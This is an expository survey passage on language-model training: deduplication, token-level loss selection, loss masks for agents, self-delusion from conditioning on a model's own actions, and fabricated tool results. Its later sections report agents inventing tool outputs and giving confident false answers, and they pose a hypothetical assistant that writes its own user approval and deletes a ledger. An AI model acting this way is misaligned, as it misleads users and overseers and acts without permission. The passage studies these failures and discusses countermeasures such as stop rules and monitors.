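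Deduplication changes how often a model encounters the same text. Elazar and colleagues computed a short code, or hash, from each document's text and counted documents with matching hashes as duplicates. About half the documents in RedPajama, a large web-based corpus, had an exact copy. In another corpus, OSCAR, the most common document was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times. Removing duplicates would leave one copy, so a model trained on the result would have much less evidence for predicting the notice.

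The share of documents that have duplicates overstates how much text deduplication would remove, because it includes the copy that developers would keep. In The Pile, a corpus whose builders deliberately repeated some sources, 139 million of 211 million documents had copies. Keeping one of each would remove about 74 million documents, or 35 percent of the total.

Exact matching also misses templates with small changes. C4 has no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues noticed unusually many documents of certain lengths. Some came from a phone-directory site that had published the same page many times with different numbers. In The Pile, nearly 1 percent of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a set of mathematics exercises to that length. A model also has to predict where those documents end.

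The formatting code that extraction leaves behind also matters. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the report on a language model for finance, found that a copy of English Wikipedia averaged only 3.06 characters per token, which suggests that a lot of formatting code remained. The model would have spent part of its training predicting that code.

### Choosing tokens by their loss

Filters that remove whole documents leave gibberish and timetables inside good ones. Lin, Gou and colleagues trained their Rho-1 models with a method that chooses individual tokens to train on. They first trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss fell noticeably on only 26 percent of them, stayed low on 51 percent, stayed high on 11 percent and rose on 12 percent. Many of the tokens whose loss kept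 fluctuating came from odd symbols, gibberish, timetables and bibliographies.

The method first trains a reference model on a small, carefully chosen set of text. For each token in the large corpus, it then computes the excess loss, which is the loss of the model being trained minus that of the reference model. Here are some invented values in bits.

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
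|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Followers" in a forum template | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The number of followers | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| A scanning error | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| The next step in a solution | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

In each batch, only the tokens with the highest excess loss count toward the training loss. These are 60 percent of all tokens for the smaller model and 70 percent for one with 7 billion parameters. The other tokens remain in the input. The rule can drop both the template and the scanning error, because training on carefully chosen text doesn't make either much easier to predict. This resembles Ahdritz and colleagues' use of a larger model to find knowable tokens. The method doesn't identify who wrote the text, so it can also drop an author's own sentence.

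Lin, Gou and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens. Average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics questions rose from 21.6 to 38.1 percent for the smaller model and from 55.8 to 66.2 percent for the larger one. In a separate experiment with 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, the smaller model improved by an average of 6.8 percent across 15 benchmarks.

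Much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of good mathematical text, including synthetic examples from GPT models. Those data steer the selection toward the kind of problem in the tests. When the researchers trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead, the best version raised accuracy only from 21.5 to 24.8 percent, and this smaller gain is better evidence of what removing noise can do.

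The loss on the unselected tokens also rose considerably during training. A model trained this way gets worse at predicting whole documents as it gets better at mathematics, so it is no longer being trained to predict the process that produces the documents. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Lin, Gou and colleagues think that very large models might learn to concentrate on useful text without token selection.

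Later methods differ in which tokens they emphasize. *ESLM* (2025) needs no reference model and concentrates on tokens with high loss or high uncertainty, on the grounds that rare and ambiguous text is informative. This rule would tend to keep scanning errors, which have high loss. *ReMiT* (2026) gives tokens different weights instead of dropping any, and its reference is a version of the model that has already had reinforcement learning. Other work, including *ssToken* (2025), applies token selection to fine-tuning. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) still uses Rho-1 for comparison.

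Developers can also use token selection to keep a model from learning something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained a classifier to find tokens related to unwanted knowledge. Filtering out these tokens gave a better trade-off between removing unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones than discarding whole documents, and it worked better as models grew. The classifier selects by subject, so it could remove a sentence whether the page's author wrote it or copied it from a manual.

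## Which tokens to train on: loss masks in fine-tuning and agent training

Unlike web pages, the data that developers use after pretraining usually label who wrote which words. When an assistant talks to a user or runs a program, software records each message with its sender's role. Developers can use these roles to decide which tokens the model should learn to produce.

### A conversation in five parts

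A chat template is a set of rules that turns such a record into a single string of tokens. It puts a marker before each message to name the sender's role, and another marker after the message. Suppose the makers of Tallybook deploy an assistant that can run the program, and a user asks it about a slow export. The token counts and losses in this table are invented.

| Part | Contents | Tokens | Loss in bits | Role in training |
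|---|---|---|---|---|
| System text | The developer's instructions and the commands the assistant may run | 40 | 60 | Only read |
| User message | A complaint that exporting is slow | 20 | 70 | Only read |
| Assistant's call | The command that times an export | 10 | 12 | Counts in the loss |
| Tool result | The row count and the elapsed time | 15 | 36 | Only read |
| Assistant's answer | An explanation that mentions the 12.4 seconds | 25 | 22 | Counts in the loss |

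A loss mask gives each token xᵢ a weight mᵢ, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the model only reads it. For a conversation of N tokens, the two losses are

unmasked loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

masked loss = −Σᵢ mᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here the unmasked loss is 200/110, or about 1.82 bits per token, and the masked loss is 34/35, or about 0.97. Without the mask, 83 percent of the total comes from text that the assistant doesn't write. Developers normally also count the marker that ends the assistant's message, because the model has to produce it to stop.

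Masked tokens still affect training. To predict "12.4" in the answer, the model has to use the tool result, and training adjusts the parameters that process the result so that the answer becomes more probable. But the loss does not penalize the model for failing to predict the 12.4 before the program printed it.

With this mask, fine-tuning looks like cloning a driver again, with the assistant as the demonstrator. But the mask selects tokens by the message they appear in, which doesn't always match who produced them. The "12.4" in the answer counts as the assistant's token even though the digits came from the program.

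### From text games to terminal sessions

In an early example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as rinsing an egg and putting it in the microwave. They computed the loss only on the actions and called this "action modeling".

After training on 3,553 expert demonstrations, the model completed 95 percent of the unfamiliar test tasks, compared with 37 percent for the best earlier system. A version trained on only 42 demonstrations completed 40 percent, and 60 percent after further training on its own successful games. Training on actions was therefore enough to play well, but the experiment did not test whether masking the game's descriptions helps, because no version of the model also learned to predict them.

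The same mask is now standard when developers fine-tune agents on recorded sessions, according to *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own data consist of 50,000 sessions in which an agent works at a computer terminal. The mask would exclude the terminal output, which makes up about 45 percent of the 0.71 billion tokens. The agent in these sessions was a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the mask does pick out a single known demonstrator, but that demonstrator is another model.

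### Reinforcement learning and text the model didn't choose

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and a program scores them. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it in the others. If A is the advantage, the amount by which a response beat expectations, each token changes the parameters roughly in the direction

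A × ∇ log pθ(token | prefix)

where ∇ log pθ is the direction that makes the token more probable. The formula assumes that the model chose the token.

That assumption fails when a response contains search results. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. The model writes a query between two markers, software inserts the passages it finds, and the model continues. A final answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Search-R1* and *R1-Searcher* (2025) both masked the retrieved passages.

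*Search-R1* includes a question about where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A search returns a passage connecting the perfume with Britney Spears. Suppose the model ignores the passage and answers "Houston", which is wrong. Without a mask, the update would make both the wrong answer and the accurate passage less probable. But the search engine returns the same passage whatever probability the model gives it, so making the passage less probable doesn't improve the search or the answer.

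Training on retrieved tokens is more dangerous when it lowers their probabilities than when it raises them. When training makes one of the model's own tokens less probable, the model samples it less often, so updates against it become rarer. A search engine keeps supplying its passages regardless, so the updates can continue until the model gives ordinary Wikipedia sentences extremely low probabilities. PPO, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues used by default, limits each update by comparing a token's new probability with its probability under the model that generated the response, but this comparison is meaningful only for tokens which that model sampled.

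They tested the mask on seven sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched for four of the sets, and the average for all seven.

| Model | Passages masked? | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Musique | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 48.0 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| | No | 38.8 | 32.5 | 10.8 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
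| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Yes | 40.6 | 28.4 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 30.3 |
| | No | 34.6 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 26.2 |

Masking helped a lot on average. The smaller model did slightly better without it on Musique and Bamboogle, but it answered so few of those questions correctly that the difference means little. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models with a simulated search engine, reports a smaller gain from masking for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 34.5 to 36.1 percent.

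*Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) gives a second reason for the mask, which is that training on retrieved text uses the model's capacity to learn how to generate outside content, when it should be learning when and how to search. This may help explain a result in *SSRL* (2025), where the model writes the "search results" itself from what it learned in earlier training. Masking them still improved performance, although the model had chosen every token. Another possible explanation is noise, since one score at the end carries little information about any particular word in a long passage. By contrast, *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but keeps the loss on the evidence that the model writes out from them.

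### Training on observations as well

The case against masking is that an agent should know what its actions do. A model that can predict a command's output has learned something about the command, which could help it choose the next command. Developers can train for this with the ordinary log loss on observations. Unlike the reward-weighted update, the log loss always makes the observed text more probable, so the result in *Search-R1* isn't evidence against training this way.

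In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model propose several alternative actions at each step of an expert's demonstration. They carried out each action and recorded the result, such as the error message a flight-booking site might show after someone enters an invalid date. They first trained the model to predict these results, then fine-tuned it on the expert's actions. The total number of training steps was the same as for a baseline that learned only from the expert.

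Scores rose for all three models in all eight environments, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 47.3 to 58.6 percent on a shopping site, from 17.2 to 25.0 percent on travel planning, and from 63.3 to 78.1 percent on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The models kept their lead after reinforcement learning in the three environments where Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried it. However, the baseline had no access to the extra interactions, so some of the gain may come from more varied data.

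Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added observation prediction to reinforcement learning itself. Their agents worked at a terminal, and often fewer than 15 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts succeeded. Failed attempts provide little signal for reinforcement learning, but they contain plenty of error messages and file listings to predict. The combined loss is

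loss = GRPO loss on actions + λ × log loss on terminal output

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The weight of the second term, λ, was 0.05. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into sessions whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks attempted five times each, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 12 successes to 23 out of 445 attempts (2.70 to 5.17 percent), and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 23 to 48 (5.17 to 10.79 percent). An 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations went only from 34 successes to 35, although it gained more on easier tests. Shrivastava and colleagues think that demonstrations and observation prediction both teach an agent how terminals respond, which would explain why combining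 them adds little on the hardest tasks.

They also turned off the reward and continued training only on predicting terminal output. Success rose by 10 points on a set of Python tasks, after they discarded sessions with malformed commands, and fell by 3.9 points on another set.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues made the change earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. If 𝒜 is the set of action tokens and 𝒪 the set of observation tokens, their loss is

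−[Σ over 𝒜 of log p + λ × Σ over 𝒪 of log p] / (|𝒜| + λ|𝒪|)

Setting λ to 0 gives the usual mask, and setting it to 1 counts actions and observations equally. In the Tallybook conversation, λ = 1 gives (34 + 36)/(35 + 15), or 1.4 bits per token.

Training models to predict observations made little difference right after fine-tuning. After the same reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 7.2 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks per attempt, compared with 5.6 percent for one trained only on actions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate was lower with observation training (11.0 versus 12.3 percent), but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was higher (27.0 versus 23.6 percent). The difference in that chance is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

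None of these agents has to predict observations once it is in use. Zhu cites a similar result in robotics. A model trained on both future video and actions acted about as well without generating video as models that did generate it.

### Where the gains come from

Training can improve both an agent's actions and its predictions without one improvement causing the other. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using a method that rewards a model for writing a prediction similar to the real next observation. In one control they scored predictions against an observation from a different moment, and in another they decided each reward by a coin flip. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, with a list of permitted actions in the prompt.

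| Training | Correct predictions, % | Solved per attempt, % | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| Real observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Models trained to predict mismatched observations or coin flips kept most of the improvement. Without the list of permitted actions, the success rate per attempt was 14.5 percent for the model trained on mismatched observations, 14.3 percent for coin flips and 9.0 percent for real observations. All three spent far fewer steps repeating themselves than the untrained model, so some of the benefit probably comes from the training process and not from knowledge about the environment.

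Che and colleagues' result may not carry over to *ECHO* and *Don't Mask the Environment*, which apply the log loss directly to the observations. Che and colleagues studied predictions that the model writes out and a program or teacher model then evaluates. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues ran their own controls on the 8-billion-parameter model, but only for supervised fine-tuning. Pairing commands with output from other sessions cut the success rate from 7.9 to 3.7 percent, while replacing the output with unrelated production logs left it at 7.9 percent. Plausible but false output evidently does harm, but the controls don't show that true output is better than irrelevant text.

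### Which observation tokens to predict

Observations contain identifiers, product names and random strings that an agent doesn't need to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the log loss on observation tokens, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, and drops tokens whose probability is already above a threshold. The gradient on a token's logit has magnitude 1 − p under the log loss and p(1 − p) under the replacement. For a token with probability 0.001, it falls from 0.999 to about 0.001, so random strings have almost no effect on training.

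The new rule favors predicting the most common result over matching the true spread of results. In the restaurant example, "delicious" follows half the time and "expensive" and "bland" a quarter of the time each. A model that matches these frequencies has an expected loss of 0.625, while a model that always predicts "delicious" has a lower loss of 0.5. The threshold stops training from pushing all the way to certainty, but the objective still favors the most common result.

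Other researchers train on selected targets or avoid predicting exact wording. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the observations and the agent's later responses to choose what the model should predict, and weights each target based on the model's prediction of it. *Antares* (2026), on agents that search code for security flaws, trains on the model's internal representations of observations. This gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the standard mask or exact-token prediction at every model size tested.

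These agent experiments don't show whether to train on system text and user messages. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues leave the prompt out of the loss at every value of λ. If system text is identical in every conversation, a model probably has little left to learn from it after a short time. Shrivastava and colleagues found that their model memorized another kind of fixed text, the warnings their software prints after a badly formatted command, within about 60 training steps. User messages vary much more, and computing the loss only on those turns produces a user simulator such as UserLM-8b.

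### What the mask leaves in the model

A mask determines whose tokens developers train the model to produce. It doesn't erase what the base model learned about users, programs and search engines, because the same parameters handle all of them. Further training can still weaken that knowledge.

How well a model can still predict terminal output after training seems to depend on the kind of training. Shrivastava and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on actions alone barely changed their models' loss on terminal output in sessions run by a different, stronger agent. But Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning on actions alone, their models predicted terminal output worse than the base model did at most positions.

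They traced this to the direction of the updates. At the start of fine-tuning, the parameter updates that improved predictions of actions and of observations pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 10 to 20 steps the similarity was indistinguishable from zero, so further training on actions no longer helped the model predict observations.

The mask also doesn't prevent a model from writing a tool result itself. In *Search-R1*, the software prevents this by stopping the model when it writes the marker that closes a search query, then inserting the retrieved passages.

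## When the model's own output becomes the record

A model that writes a search result itself then reads it as if the search engine had returned it.

During training, every token in the prefix came from the document process, but in a rollout some came from the model, and the network processes both kinds alike. It learned to use earlier tokens as evidence about the people and events behind a document. The tokens it sampled have no such people or events behind them, so in any rollout some of its inferences can be wrong. This problem is separate from compounding errors, because even a model that matched the document process exactly would have it.

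### Two levers

A machine has two levers. Before each round, a coin toss sets one of two tasks. In task 1 only lever 1 pays, and in task 2 only lever 2 does. An expert who knows the task pulls the lever that pays 90 percent of the time. The written records show which lever the expert pulled and whether it paid, but not the task.

A model trained on many such records learns that the expert pulls each lever half the time. It also learns what a pull implies. If the record shows lever 1, Bayes' rule gives

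P(task 1 | lever 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The model therefore predicts a payout with probability 0.9, which is correct for the expert's pulls.

When the model plays, it gives each lever probability 1/2. Suppose the sampling program draws lever 1. The prefix is then the same as when the expert pulled lever 1, so the model again gives task 1 a probability of 0.9 and predicts a payout with probability 0.9. But the draw was random and unrelated to the task, so the true chance of a payout is 0.5. If the program had drawn lever 2, the model would have been just as confident of task 2. Its expected loss on the outcome is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that assigns probability 0.5 to a payout.

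In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error a self-delusion. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert always opens the box with the prize. A model that picks a box at random then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the box has a one-half chance of holding the frog.

### Conditioning and intervening

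Conditioning on an action means treating it as evidence about whatever led to it. Intervening means setting the action from outside, so that it affects what happens next but carries no information about what came before. Causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, writes an intervention as do(action). For the levers,

P(success | lever 1) = Σ over tasks of P(success | task, lever 1) × P(task | lever 1) = 0.9

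P(success | do(lever 1)) = Σ over tasks of P(success | task, lever 1) × P(task) = 0.5

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Conditioning uses the probability of each task given the pull, and intervening uses its probability before the pull.

Ortega and colleagues show that a model that samples each action from its ordinary predictions does not, in general, imitate the expert. To imitate the expert, the model has to treat its own past actions as interventions and the environment's responses as ordinary evidence. The resulting policy samples a task according to its current probability, then does what the expert would do in that task. Under broad conditions, this policy converges to the expert's behavior.

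Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-lever machine. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best lever pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The missing payout divides the odds that lever 3, rather than any other given lever, is the best by 3. But a model that conditions on its own pull also multiplies those odds by 6, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds that the pulled lever is the best.

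In one of three sample runs, a model that conditioned on its own actions pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, although lever 1 was the best. In another, it settled on lever 2. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling lever 1. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why a model can get stuck on a worse lever.

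### When the error vanishes

If the prefix reveals the task, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because the pull adds no information about the task. The error also disappears if no hidden circumstance influenced both the recorded action and its result. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small if the observations are very informative about the hidden circumstance. With the two levers, a single real outcome is enough to identify the task. If lever 1 pays, the task must be task 1, whoever pulled the lever.

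The order of cause and effect matters as well. If someone placed the prize only after seeing which box the player had opened, the choice would determine where the prize is, and conditioning on it would be correct. Fiction often works like this. When a model writing a story states that Ines keeps bees, that becomes true in the story, and later sentences should follow from it. Treating its own statements as evidence causes errors when the model writes about the real world. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". On most real pages that name an author, the writer had looked up the name, so the model's later predictions treat Maxwell as the author and repeat the error.

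Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers because it has counted its own first answer as evidence about the menu.

### Separate training signals for actions and observations

Ortega and colleagues' remedy trains the model on two signals. The first, which they call factual teaching, is for observations. The model makes a prediction, the environment responds, and the log loss scores the prediction. The second, which they call counterfactual teaching, is for actions. The model predicts what the expert would do, then samples an action of its own. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the log loss scores the probability the model gave that choice, but the record continues with the model's action. The teaching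 is counterfactual because the loss depends on an action that nobody took.

In the two-lever example, a model trained this way would pull lever 1 equally often in both tasks, and the lever would give a reward half the time, so the model's prediction would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

This method needs an expert who knows the hidden task and can respond to the model's moves. A fixed collection of recordings isn't enough, because if a recording shows lever 2 and the model samples lever 1, the recording doesn't show what should follow lever 1. Another recording that starts with lever 1 probably comes from the other task. More recordings don't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

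In a conversation, either party may write any given word, so the model would need both signals for every token. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word and the model's own version of that word as two different symbols. With two possible words and three positions, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. A chat template already makes the distinction by labeling each message with its sender. But fine-tuning on example answers doesn't teach the model to use the labels that way, because the people who wrote those answers often knew things that the prefix leaves out.

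### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues looked for the error in a small trained transformer. Their game has a padlock with 15 switches that start in random positions. The player flips one switch per turn, and the padlock opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change from game to game. The training data came from simulated experts who knew the whole code and needed at most 15 moves.

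The transformer could learn the ten fixed positions but not the last five, which appeared nowhere in the text. It could also learn that experts flip only switches that are in the wrong position. When the model played, it flipped some of the last five switches without access to the code and still predicted that the padlock would open.

The error is easiest to follow in a smaller version with three fixed switches and three that change. After the model had set the fixed switches and flipped the other three in turn, it predicted with nearly 100 percent probability that the padlock would open. It had tried only four of the eight possible combinations, including the starting one, so the padlock should have opened in about half of such games.

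Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, recorded whether the padlock opened, and trained the model further on those games. They also trained another model from scratch on random moves, without expert games. The delusion measure in the table is the divergence between the model's prediction that the padlock will open and the true probability.

| Model | Delusion measure | Games won, % |
|---|---|---|
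| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.28 |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.05 |
| Trained on random moves only | – | 0.05 |

Retraining reduced the false confidence nearly eightfold but barely changed how often the model won. The expert games were still valuable, as the last row shows, because they taught the model the rules and the fixed part of the code. Douglas and colleagues argue that learning from experts first and removing the delusion afterwards takes less data than starting from the model's own play.

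Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining removes the error in the limit. Unlike Ortega and colleagues' method, it needs no expert and no access to the hidden code. The game only has to draw a fresh code independently of the model's moves and return the outcome.

Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text enters its training corpus, learning from it will only confirm the model's errors. The padlock model also learned from its own output, but its training data included the padlock's real responses, which could correct its errors. A web page that a model wrote from start to finish contains no such response, so training on it would not correct a wrong guess about who wrote a paper.

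### Expecting later moves to be bad

Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns the model's future actions. It arises when a developer asks a predictor for the moves of a player who wins.

In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later. Starting with a diamond and later choosing a heart always loses. The training data come from players who choose at random, so one game in eight has three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. Only a third of the winning games therefore start with a diamond, and a predictor asked to continue a winning game starts with a diamond only a third of the time.

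This is a correct prediction about those random players but a poor way to play. The model would have followed a first diamond with two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. The predictor undervalues the first diamond because the players in its data usually didn't play the other two.

If the model plays many games and learns from them, the first diamond becomes more attractive each time, as a short calculation shows.

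| Who chooses the cards | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for a winning game | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same after one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this converges to an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability and the game has finitely many steps and states.

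Their tic-tac-toe experiment partly supports this. They trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, and retrained it twice on its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.83. When it moved second, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there. Their measure of incoherence, the divergence between the model's play when asked to win and its ordinary play, didn't fall steadily. With the model moving first, it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and back up to 4.63. The theorem guarantees coherence only in the limit, so the experiment neither contradicts nor confirms it.

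### Asking for success and getting luck

Some systems choose actions by predicting which ones would accompany a good result. Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, trains a transformer on recorded games or robot movements in which each step is labeled with the total reward still to come. To use the trained model, the developer writes a high reward into the prefix and carries out the actions the model predicts. The White win in the chess file's header works the same way.

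Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the method fails when rewards depend on chance. In their example, a player has three actions. The first always earns 1 point. The second earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 otherwise, an average of −2.5. The third is another gamble, which never earns exactly 1 point. The recorded players chose among the three at random.

Suppose the developer asks for 1 point. Among the recorded rounds that earned 1 point, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the second action and got lucky. The model copies these proportions, and its average result is

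2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

A model asked to score 1 point does worse than a player who always takes the safe action, however much data it trains on, because the rounds that scored 1 point include none in which the gamble lost. For the same reason, a language model prompted with the title "How I became a millionaire" should sometimes describe buying a lottery ticket.

Paster and colleagues prove that the method reliably reaches a goal only if knowing that a player reached it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does. A high total reward usually fails this condition because it is partly evidence of good luck. Ortega and colleagues had made the same point about planning in general. Writing a goal into the prefix is an action, and conditioning on it gives the model false evidence about its situation.

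Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each recording's actual reward with the average reward of its group. A neural network sorts the recordings into groups, and training penalizes the network if a recording's group helps predict how the environment responded. In the gambling example, the groups could be the three actions, so the safe action would be labeled 1 and the gamble −2.5. Given a target reward of 1, a model trained on these labels then takes the safe action.

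In the gambling game, ESPER averaged 1.0, the best possible, while ordinary Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a version of the number puzzle 2048, where the computer places new tiles at random, ESPER won 81 percent of games and Decision Transformer won 57 percent. Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all 5 million frames of the recordings instead of 5 percent of them. ESPER did worse at 2048 than a perfect player, and it has to learn a model of the environment, which may not be possible for more complicated environments.

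### Tool results that no tool returned

Suppose the Tallybook assistant writes the command that times an export. If nothing stops the model there, it will probably invent a plausible time, say 12.4 seconds, just as it adds timings after generating "I ran this three times". The model then explains the 12.4 seconds as if the program had run.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) counted how often models report a tool's result when no tool has returned anything. Thirteen models answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The rate ranged from 0 percent of runs for GPT-4o to 42.5 percent for the open model Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because the fixed rule used to detect these cases missed about a third of those that language-model judges found. Most of the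 models are now several generations old.

Much of the problem lay in the software around the models. Gurram examined 469 runs in which one of the commercial models had called no tool. In 462 of them, the model had written both a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software did not stop the model after the call, and it accepted the final answer without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and in 93.5 percent with its built-in format for tool calls, so the rates depend on the software as well as the model.

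Invented results are hard to detect from the answer alone. Gemini-2.0-Flash passed a simple text-matching test on 63.4 percent of tasks because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked which tools had run and what they had returned, the pass rate fell to 5.6 percent.

### User messages that no user wrote

A chat model can also write the user's next message. The template ends each reply with a marker, and in the training data a user message often comes next, so the model may write one if the software keeps sampling past the marker.

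A user message written by the model could do more harm than a wrong number. Suppose the Tallybook assistant asks whether it may delete the old ledger, then writes a user message saying yes. In real conversations, such a message is strong evidence of what the user wants, so a model that conditions on it will delete the ledger without the user's permission.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests whether chat models can write user messages by placing the marker for a user's turn after an answer, either the model's own or one from a real conversation, and letting the model continue. If the message responds sensibly to the answer, the model has learned something about how users react. Naous and colleagues found that larger assistant models were little better than smaller ones at playing users. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 1-billion-parameter version on only one of six measures.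 Both studies prompted the models to write user messages, so neither shows how often a deployed assistant writes one unprompted.

### Stop rules and real results

A stop rule ends sampling when the model writes a particular marker. *Search-R1* stops sampling after search queries, and software can do the same after any tool call. Software can also stop sampling at the marker that closes an answer, then wait for the user. Everything between the model's messages then comes from outside the model, as it did in the recorded conversations.

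Gurram recommends a stop rule after each call, the model's built-in call format, or software that rejects a final answer if an earlier call never ran. The study didn't compare runs with and without a stop rule, so the evidence for the rule comes from the cause Gurram identified and the improvement in Qwen2.5-14B's tool calls.

Real results resolve the lever problem only if they contain the missing fact. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what happens when they don't. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool on 688 questions, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and always returned something unusable. In 14.1 percent of cases, the model gave a false answer, such as a value the result didn't support or an invented rule that supposedly prevented it from answering.

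| What the tool returned | False answers, % |
|---|---|
| An error message (server failure or timeout) | 0.0 |
| "OK", but with the text cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| "OK", but with no data | 8.1 |
| "OK", but without the field in question | 14.0 |
| "OK", but with outdated information | 18.6 |
| "OK", but with a garbled value | 23.3 |
| "OK", but with the value blacked out | 45.3 |

The model reported failures accurately when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but returned no value, the model had to notice that the value was missing, and it sometimes gave a false answer, probably because in most text a usable value follows "OK". Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. False answers fell to 0.87 percent. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one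 got worse.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in longer tasks with real files and databases. They made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 percent of these runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 38.3 percent when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3 percent when the operating system refused access to a file. In most of the other refused-access runs, the agent said it couldn't get the data. In one run with partial data, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750 dollars.

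Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compares the values in an agent's answer with what the tools returned, and can prompt the agent to revise. A stronger language model also reviews the agent's steps after an error. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. The comparison catches numbers that the agent has invented. It would probably miss the 32,000 dollars, because that total agrees with the rows the tool returned.

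## What imitation can mean for a model of text

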